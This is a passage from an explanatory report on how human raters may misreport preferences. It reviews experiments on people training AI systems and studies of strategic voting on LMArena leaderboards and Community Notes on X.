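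*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports that a related bonus scheme, the peer truth serum, corrected workers' biases and raised the accuracy of their answers by up to 80%. According to Shnayder and colleagues, uninformative equilibria didn't appear to be a problem in that study, perhaps because its tasks had many possible answers, which would have made it harder for workers to coordinate on one. Raters who choose only between A and B would not face that difficulty.

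Lehmann also describes an experiment by Karger and co-authors (2021), in which 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts. The researchers told some participants that they would earn most by predicting what a panel of proven forecasters would say. Those participants made more accurate forecasts than people with no such incentive. This incentive resembles checking raters against the designers' gold labels. Guessing what experts think can improve answers to factual questions, but on a question of taste it only shows what raters think the experts prefer.

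Lehmann judges the evidence for these schemes "sparse and weak", mainly because people struggle to understand how their answers affect their pay. Better instructions may help more. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an experiment with 307 people labelling images, in which clear rules improved accuracy by 14% compared with general standards, while a bonus for accuracy improved it by 3%.

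### Agreement checks and recorded disagreement

None of these experiments paid people to agree on which AI response was better, so applying their results to preference labels is an inference. The checks that AI projects use are also cruder than the schemes above. *Just Put a Human in the Loop* (2025), a study of AI assistance on subjective labelling tasks, used four items on which agreement had been very high as test questions for annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a check it calls common in practice, in which the project compares a rater's labels with an expert's. If the project records only whether each label matches the expert's, the best test is to accept raters whose average agreement exceeds a threshold.

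In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), people had to score above 80% on ten test comparisons, which meant giving at least nine expected answers, before they could judge pairs of chatbot responses. Someone who gives the expected answer 90% of the time would pass about 74% of the time, compared with about 38% for someone who gives it 80% of the time. The test screens out careless raters, but if some items depend on taste, it also screens out careful raters with less common preferences, and the remaining raters will agree with one another more than the original applicants would have.

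Researchers have measured how much agreement rises when raters and labels are removed, as in HelpSteer2, but not how much the remaining raters change their labels to pass such checks. In the necklace example, if both raters who preferred the short response switched because they expected to lose work over their labels, the project would record a unanimous preference for the long response instead of a three-to-two split.

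The Halloween experiment gives a reason to expect some switching among raters, but its players saw the others' claims after every round and could see the payment rule. Most raters see neither, and many may not know that their taste is unusual. Raters may have a stronger incentive to switch, though, because the players were competing for about a dollar, while a contractor may fear losing a job.

Paying raters for agreement can also increase recorded disagreement. Under the third rule, which was hard to work out, more than half of the players used a strategy close to claiming a candy at random. Two such players would match about half the time, compared with 63% for two honest players. In the groups that settled on claiming M&M's, the claims matched almost every time, even though 55% of the candies were gummy bears.

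## Experiments with people who know they are training an AI system

Unlike the children in the Halloween game, raters usually know that their labels will shape an AI system. A few experiments have tested whether this knowledge changes people's answers. The participants knew very different amounts about how the system would use what they did.

### Bargaining in front of an AI that learns

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, a standard way to study fairness. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

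In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. In every round, the training group also saw a picture of a webcam and a note that the offer would train AI.

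The training group accepted fewer unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less, and about as many fair ones. Rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little, because the researchers paid each of them only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all the unfair offers earned about five cents less on average than someone who accepted them all.

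The follow-up session paid 15%, so the training group might have given up a few cents to get a more generous AI later. A second experiment tested this by adding a group who trained an AI that only other people would meet. The paper plots acceptance rates without giving the numbers, but its test statistics give a rough idea of how large the changes were.

| Experiment | What participants knew | Participants | Drop in acceptance of unfair offers, compared with controls |
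|---|---|---|---|
| First | They would meet the AI they trained | 110 (103 controls) | about 0.4 standard deviations |
| Second | They would meet the AI they trained | 127 (101 controls) | about 0.6 standard deviations |
| Second | Only other people would meet it | 107 (same controls) | about 0.7 standard deviations |

The two training groups in the second experiment behaved alike (p = 0.69 for the difference on unfair offers), so the shift didn't depend on meeting the AI later. Both groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the controls, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4.

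Treiman and colleagues conclude that people are intrinsically motivated to make AI fair. They also consider reciprocity, since participants may have trained the AI well for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training an AI from the effect of feeling watched, because control participants never saw the webcam. A picture of a camera might make people act on principle whether or not an AI is learning from them.

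Whether the extra rejections count as misreports depends on what the AI was supposed to learn. If a developer wanted to know which offers people accept in ordinary life, these choices would mislead the system, since people accept more low offers when they don't think they are training an AI. If the developer wanted to know which offers people consider fair, the same choices might be better evidence than the controls'. The researchers deliberately left the AI's goal open, so participants had to guess how it would use their answers and couldn't have calculated a best response to a known rule. Treiman and colleagues predict that people would adapt if they knew the goal, for example by punishing low offers more if the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings.

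### Whether the change lasts

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Some of the five may overlap with the two earlier experiments, so the papers shouldn't count as seven independent results.

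The new finding was that the shift persisted in a second session, when no one was training an AI. Participants who had trained one in the first session still behaved differently from those who hadn't. Someone who had rejected low offers only to teach the AI would have had no reason to keep rejecting them. The first session may have created a habit, or participants may have wanted to be consistent.

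This makes it harder to find out what raters really think. A project might try to detect misreporting by asking raters the same questions again when nothing is at stake and treating the second answers as sincere. If the first session changed how people respond, the second answers would reflect the same change, and the project would find no misreporting.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In the WashU article, Kool suggests that people may have been doing what took the least effort. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments in which accepting unfair offers would have earned participants the most, both at the time and later. People who knew they were training an AI still rejected unfair offers. The researchers interpret this as intuition based on social norms rather than deliberate pursuit of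 personal gain.

That seems right about personal gain, but someone who gives up money to make an AI fairer is also acting strategically. The follow-up is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that participants were trying to maximize their earnings than against the idea that they were trying to influence the AI.

Participants in the ultimatum game also mostly pushed the AI in the same direction. Treiman and colleagues point out that people define fairness differently in other settings. For example, some would give a kidney to whoever has waited longest and others to whoever needs it most urgently. If both groups shift their answers when they know they are training an AI, the recorded disagreement could grow even though nobody's opinion has changed. The researchers also mention people with worse aims. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users intentionally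 taught it to write racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Labels that depend on what the rater thinks the AI can do

Raters may also change their labels because of what they expect the AI to do with them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. A rater watches a clip of each and picks the better one. The clip of the cliff road shows a fast, successful drive, but a car trained to imitate it may not drive as well.

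Suppose driving the cliff road successfully is worth 1, going over the edge −1 and the safe road 0. A rater who expects the trained car to succeed 60% of the time values the cliff road at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and picks it, while a rater who expects success 40% of the time values it at −0.2 and picks the safe road. The two raters want the same things, but their labels conflict because they disagree about the car's ability. A project that pooled their labels would mistake this disagreement for a difference in preferences.

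To test whether raters do this, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare clips from a driving simulator. They told participants that the aim was to improve a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one along the same route, both legal.

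People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the safe-video group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video fell between the two and didn't differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them less cautious, or both.

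Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the quality checks, which included strongly preferring the good driving in two obvious comparisons, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They then analysed only the answers given with extremely high confidence. If the crash video changed which comparisons people felt sure about, the groups' averages would reflect different mixtures of clips as well as different preferences.

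Before labelling, the two groups who watched a video wrote about which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated how safe these comments made the car sound, and the crash group's comments scored lower. Participants had clearly noticed the crash, but it might have made them warier of fast driving in general without changing their estimate of what this car could do. They may also have taken the crash as a hint that the researchers wanted them to care about safety.

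The shift in labels doesn't look like strategic misreporting. Participants could make it without knowing how the project would combine their labels or how anyone else would answer. The instructions described the labels as a way to improve the car, so a rater who found the faster drive more impressive but chose the cautious one as a better lesson for it was answering the question the researchers asked. If the instructions had asked only which drive was better, the same choice would have been a strategic misreport, though a developer would see the same label in either case.

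Whether such labels improve the AI depends on whether the rater's beliefs are accurate. Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent moved around a grid with cliffs and some share of its moves were random. Simulated raters labelled its routes based on how many random moves they expected. When half of the moves were random, agents trained by raters who knew this scored −7.36 on average. Agents trained by raters who expected no random moves scored −8.45, because they learned to walk too close to the cliffs. When no moves were random, agents scored 7.92 with raters who knew this and 3.47 with raters who expected half to be random. However, when 10% of moves were random, agents scored higher with raters who expected none (3.11) than with raters who had the correct belief (1.47).

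They also prove a limit on the damage for a simplified case where the labels contain no noise and the trained agent obeys all of them. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. With γ at 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters how the current system behaves before they label. They warn that a developer could abuse this by hiding the system's failures to steer labels towards a result it wants. A rater misled in this way still gives a sincere label, so checking raters for honesty would not find the problem.

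### Telling people what the algorithm pays attention to

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, told people something about how the algorithm would learn from them. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. After exclusions, 657 people recruited online used it for two five-minute sessions. Songs were chosen at random in both sessions, so any difference between groups came from the instructions.

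At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and then recommend songs to them. They told the rest that the study would measure what people like in general. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They gave the remaining third no such information.

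| What the researchers told participants | Compared with | Change in likes and dislikes per person |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm will pay more attention to likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 |
| The algorithm will pay more attention to listening time | No information | −3.0 |
| You will get personal recommendations | The study measures general taste | +3.6 |

People who were told that likes mattered used the buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to hear more songs and give the algorithm more information.

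Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Their best evidence is that expecting recommendations also increased clicks on the pause, back and fast-forward controls, which the instructions never mentioned. They also note that people told about listening time used the like button less, although nobody had mentioned the button. This is weaker evidence, because telling people that listening time counts for more implies that the buttons count for less.

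These counts measure how much feedback people gave but not whether it was true. The researchers had no separate record of which songs each person liked, and someone who presses "like" on twice as many songs may be reporting more of their real opinions. Most of the measured change could therefore be honest feedback from people who had learned how to influence the algorithm.

The survey afterwards provides better evidence of false labels. The researchers asked participants whether, outside the study, they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified about 47% of the answers as clear accounts of doing so, 28% as not doing so and 25% as unclear. These shares are rough, because the paper reports a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the first and the question itself suggested examples. But some answers were specific. One person said they had given a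 thumbs-up during the experiment to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill up with the same artist.

These listeners misreported because they expected the algorithm to generalize too broadly from one click, and they corrected for it in advance. Unlike the raters in the proofs, they weren't trying to outvote anyone, since their likes affected their own recommendations. Raters labelling preferences could make the same kind of correction. A rater who likes the short answer to the necklace question might still pick the long one, for fear that the chatbot would become terse about everything.

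People also adapted when they had little to gain. Half the participants believed they were helping to measure general taste, which put them in much the same position as most raters. When they learned what the algorithm paid attention to, they changed their behaviour about as much as the participants who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found this surprising, because people who expected recommendations had more reason to respond. Habits from real music platforms may explain it. Stakes did seem to matter in another comparison, where the promise of recommendations led people who used music platforms more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, and everyone else to give 1.5 more.

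### No direct test of the pooling rule

No published experiment appears to have compared how preference raters behave when they are told different rules for combining their labels. The study by Cen and colleagues comes closest, because it varied only what people believed about the algorithm. Participants were told which of their actions would count, but not how the algorithm would combine their answers with other people's. The laboratory elections varied the rule for combining votes, but the experimenters set the voters' preferences with money.

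## Public rating systems where raters know the rule and care about the result

Most paid raters know little about how a project will combine their labels, and few have a stake in the result. Raters on two kinds of public system often know the rule and care about the result. Chatbot leaderboards rank AI models by visitors' votes, and Community Notes lets users of the social network X decide which corrections appear under posts. Anyone can look up the rules for these systems, and researchers can change or remove some of the published ratings and rerun the rules. This shows how much influence a few raters could have, but not what those raters privately think.

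### How votes become a leaderboard

On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each AI model one score, then rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their head-to-head votes, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. A small change in the votes can therefore swap the ranks of models that visitors like almost equally.

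The calculation is the same as in pooled training, except that it scores AI models instead of single responses. The ranking therefore tends to follow a Borda count. This means a rater can move a favourite model up by voting between two others, much as false labels about green and red helped blue in the colour example.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that rankings affect model use, publicity and funding, so model developers have a strong reason to interfere. They calculated how far interference could distort the rankings, using a public set of over 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models.

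| What changes | Largest rise for any model | How common large rises are |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes, up to about 10% of the total | 20 places | 23 models can rise more than 10 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit the model, up to about 10% of the total | 15 places | – |
| Ten extra copies of another model on the leaderboard | 15 places | Most rises are between 1 and 7 places |
| Extra copies and well-chosen prompts together | 45 places | 9 models can rise more than 10 places |

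Small rises take far fewer votes. Many models could climb two or three places with about 2,000 strategic votes, less than 2% of the total. The easiest models to move were those just below a cluster of models with close scores.

The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, have about as many votes as the dataset. Its main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same 2% would be about 100,000 votes.

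Two earlier papers gave lower figures for the number of votes needed. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank in experiments on about 1.7 million past votes. The scoring formula may explain part of the gap. The second paper used chess-style Elo ratings, which give recent votes more weight, so a new vote doesn't lose influence as old ones accumulate. Fleisig and colleagues note that LMArena now uses Bradley-Terry scores, which weight all votes equally.

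All three papers used recorded or simulated votes. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move a live ranking, for ethical reasons. Their main results assume that voters know which models they are comparing, although leaderboards are designed to hide this. Their figures are estimates of what a determined group could do and don't show how often anyone has done it.

Two of the changes in the table involve no false votes. A model's supporters can ask the kinds of questions it handles well and then vote honestly, and a search for insincere votes would not detect this. Adding another model can also reorder the rest, as including green did for red and blue, probably without any bad intent. In the LMArena data, 42% of models ranked at least one place higher among the rest because one other model was present, although random variation in the votes accounts for some of these shifts.

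National elections provide some evidence that people try to manipulate a vote when they know the rule and care who wins. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, has used the Borda count in some elections. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people there voted strategically and put forward extra candidates, and both tactics worked. Nauru uses a variant that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. Observers found the same tactics there, but they had much less effect.

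Fleisig and colleagues adapted the Nauru idea to leaderboards by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. In their best version, the largest rise from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They also suggest looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help and sometimes hurt it. The earlier paper on voting-based leaderboards describes safeguards that its researchers introduced with Chatbot Arena's developers and estimates that they substantially increase the cost of an attack.

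### How Community Notes requires agreement

On Community Notes, users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The published rule tries to find notes that people who usually disagree both consider helpful. It models each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

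The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. Raters who tend to disagree get viewpoints with opposite signs. The last term raises the predicted rating if a note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint and lowers it if they clash. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic test, under which X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

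Fitting also penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint and slant (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). The algorithm therefore attributes ratings to helpfulness only where shared viewpoints don't explain them.

Suppose 100 people rate a note, 80 with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, and the baseline is 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues obtained from the real data. If we ignore the penalties, the note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.17.

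| | One-sided note | Broadly liked note | Broadly liked note after six raters switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Estimated helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Published | No | Yes | No |

A simple average would favour the one-sided note. Under the Community Notes rule, its helpfulness would stay at 0.33 even if the larger side had 800 supporters instead of 80. A group therefore can't get a note published just by bringing in more people who share its viewpoint. Individual exaggeration also has a limited effect, because ratings must fall between 0 and 1, so the most a rater can do is change an honest "somewhat helpful" to one of the extremes.

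The midpoint gives both sides equal weight, so each rater on the smaller side has four times as much influence as one on the larger side. This also makes it easier for the smaller side to block a note. In the example, six of its raters can hide the broadly liked note by switching to "not helpful", while it would take 21 on the larger side. The real algorithm is more complicated, because the switched ratings would also change its estimates of the raters' viewpoints.

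A labelling project could use a similar rule to find responses that raters with different tastes agree are good, but it would need many labels from each rater on items that other people also rated. Preference datasets with one label per pair don't provide this.

### How many raters it takes to block a note

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million Community Notes ratings from 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings. Among ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts, the most active raters were also the most politically one-sided.

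The researchers then reran X's published algorithm without the most active raters. Removing ten people hid 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that would otherwise have been public, or 3%. Removing 10,000 people, less than 1% of raters, had much larger effects. Of the notes that the algorithm rated "not helpful" in at least one of the two runs, with or without these people, only 69% got that rating in both.

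These figures probably overstate the effect on the live system. X normally locks a note's status after 14 days, and Nudo and colleagues lifted the lock so that any note's status could change. Ten very active people also account for many ratings, and removing the same number of ratings at random might have hidden some notes too. The experiment measures how much the results depend on these raters, and doesn't test whether they rate honestly.

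Truong and colleagues studied dishonest raters, but only in simulations. They generated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes of known helpfulness, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed in a pattern that matched the real data. Some raters deliberately marked down notes that deserved publication.

| Simulated dishonest raters | Share of raters needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mark down all helpful notes, without coordinating | about 12% | Almost no helpful notes appear |
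| Mark down only helpful notes with one slant | about 20% | Almost no helpful notes with that slant appear, and others are unaffected |
| The same, when honest raters are also polarised or mostly rate one side's notes | as little as 5% | About 90% of the targeted helpful notes stay hidden |

Community Notes guards against such raters by discarding the ratings of people who match the eventual verdict on fewer than two thirds of the notes it checks. In the simulations, this filter worked well when fewer than about 10% of raters were dishonest. Above about 12%, the dishonest raters changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable.

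Five per cent of the roughly 1.15 million raters in the dataset that Truong and colleagues used would be about 58,000 people. However, the simulated raters were spread randomly across notes, and a group that concentrated on a few notes would need far fewer members, as the six raters in the example illustrate.

Delaying a Community Note may also be enough to greatly reduce its effect. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite research that posts received about 50% fewer reposts if a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer if it appeared after about 48 hours.

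Earlier studies, which Truong and colleagues acknowledge, found that published notes are generally accurate and reduce the spread of misleading posts. Defenders of the system can cite this evidence, but the studies provide less information about blocked notes, where a small group would have the most influence.

### Why a dissenting rating is hard to interpret

A rater who marks a good note as unhelpful might want to hide it, might honestly find it unconvincing, or might have misread it, and the recorded rating is the same in each case. Political patterns don't reliably show which reason applies. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, raters are more likely to call a note unhelpful if its writer belongs to the opposing political side. But people often find their opponents' arguments unpersuasive, so a partisan who always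 votes the same way may be sincere.

Blocked notes aren't good evidence that raters were dishonest. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed to publish at least 30% of helpful notes when every rater was honest and unpolarised, and more than 80% when honest raters differed greatly in leniency.

Chuai and colleagues looked for signs of strategic rating in real data by comparing ratings from the four hours before and after a note became public. They classified raters by how often each had agreed with the note's writer in the past. Of 43,782 notes that X displayed, 30.2% later disappeared as more ratings came in.

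Raters who usually agreed with a note's writer became more supportive after the note was displayed, as did most other raters. Those who usually disagreed with the writer became more negative, especially towards notes that later disappeared. This group gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings this group gave after display, estimated helpfulness rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

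Chuai and colleagues think ideological or strategic rating is a more likely explanation for these disappearances than poor notes. The rerun doesn't establish this, because removing people who usually disagree with a writer would make almost any of that writer's notes look more helpful. Different people may also have rated the notes before and after display, so the shift could come from new raters with honest objections. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation with their data.

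A better test would have the same people rate the same notes twice, once when their ratings could affect publication and once in private, with no effect on publication. Raters are often inconsistent, so some answers would change anyway. A comparison group would need to rate privately both times, and only the extra changes in the first group would suggest strategic rating. Half of the first group should do the private ratings first, because the people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept behaving differently after the training ended.

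The music-player experiment came close to this design, but it compared different people instead of the same people with and without a stake.

### What happened when agreement began to matter

A change in the rule can also provide evidence, because raters' private views are unlikely to change on the same day. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied one such change in *Auditing the Auditors*. In September 2022, Community Notes introduced a score that rises when a user's rating matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it doesn't. New users must reach a minimum score before they can write notes, so those who want to write them have a reason to predict the verdict, much like contractors whose employers check their agreement with other raters.

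The researchers model such a rater's report as a weighted average of a private judgement and the verdict the rater expects. If a rater privately rates a note 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and gives the two equal weight, the report is 0.5. They prove that if raters conform in this way, the algorithm's estimates of helpfulness will be wrong for at least some notes, however many ratings it collects.

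They then compared real ratings before and after 1 October 2022.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Average distance of minority raters' viewpoints from the centre | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between ratings and the match of viewpoint and slant, for 1,202 people active in both periods | 0.79 | 0.53 |

New users joining could have caused the first two changes, so the researchers also followed a fixed group of 1,202 people. In this group, viewpoint became a much weaker predictor of how someone would rate a note, as expected if raters were conforming. In a separate comparison, people who had joined before the change moved further toward the majority over the following months than people who joined after it.

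Raters on the minority side also shifted away from controversial topics. From the 12 weeks before the change to the 12 weeks after, the share of their ratings that went to notes on these topics fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters (p = 0.028). Choosing not to rate a note hides disagreement much as a misreport does, though it isn't one.

This is suggestive evidence of conformity, but there are other possible causes. In the same autumn, the notes became visible to all US users, Elon Musk bought the platform, and the US held midterm elections. The platform also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time. The algorithm's errors in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76% after the change, and a model that fits worse would produce a weaker correlation even if nobody was conforming. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the evidence observational and say their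 comparisons of controversial and other topics don't identify the mechanism.

Conformity in 2022 is compatible with the more negative ratings that Chuai and colleagues found in later data. A user who wants to keep a good score may go along with the likely verdict on most notes but still oppose a few that matter to them. These tendencies would distort the ratings in different directions, so little dissent overall wouldn't rule out targeted blocking.

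Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their viewpoint and leniency, whether or not they agree with the majority. On later Community Notes data, this reduced the average prediction error by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The method would stop penalising a consistent minority, but raters' weights would still depend on their ratings. A partisan who rated strictly by side would be very predictable, so the method might reward raters for ignoring a note's quality. The researchers haven't tested its effect on incentives, which they describe as a separate question.

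A platform could get stronger evidence by introducing a new rule to a random half of its raters first. Elections and changes of ownership would affect both halves, so a difference between them would be much easier to attribute to the rule. Meta and TikTok use X's core algorithm in their own rating systems and could run this test when they change how they score raters.
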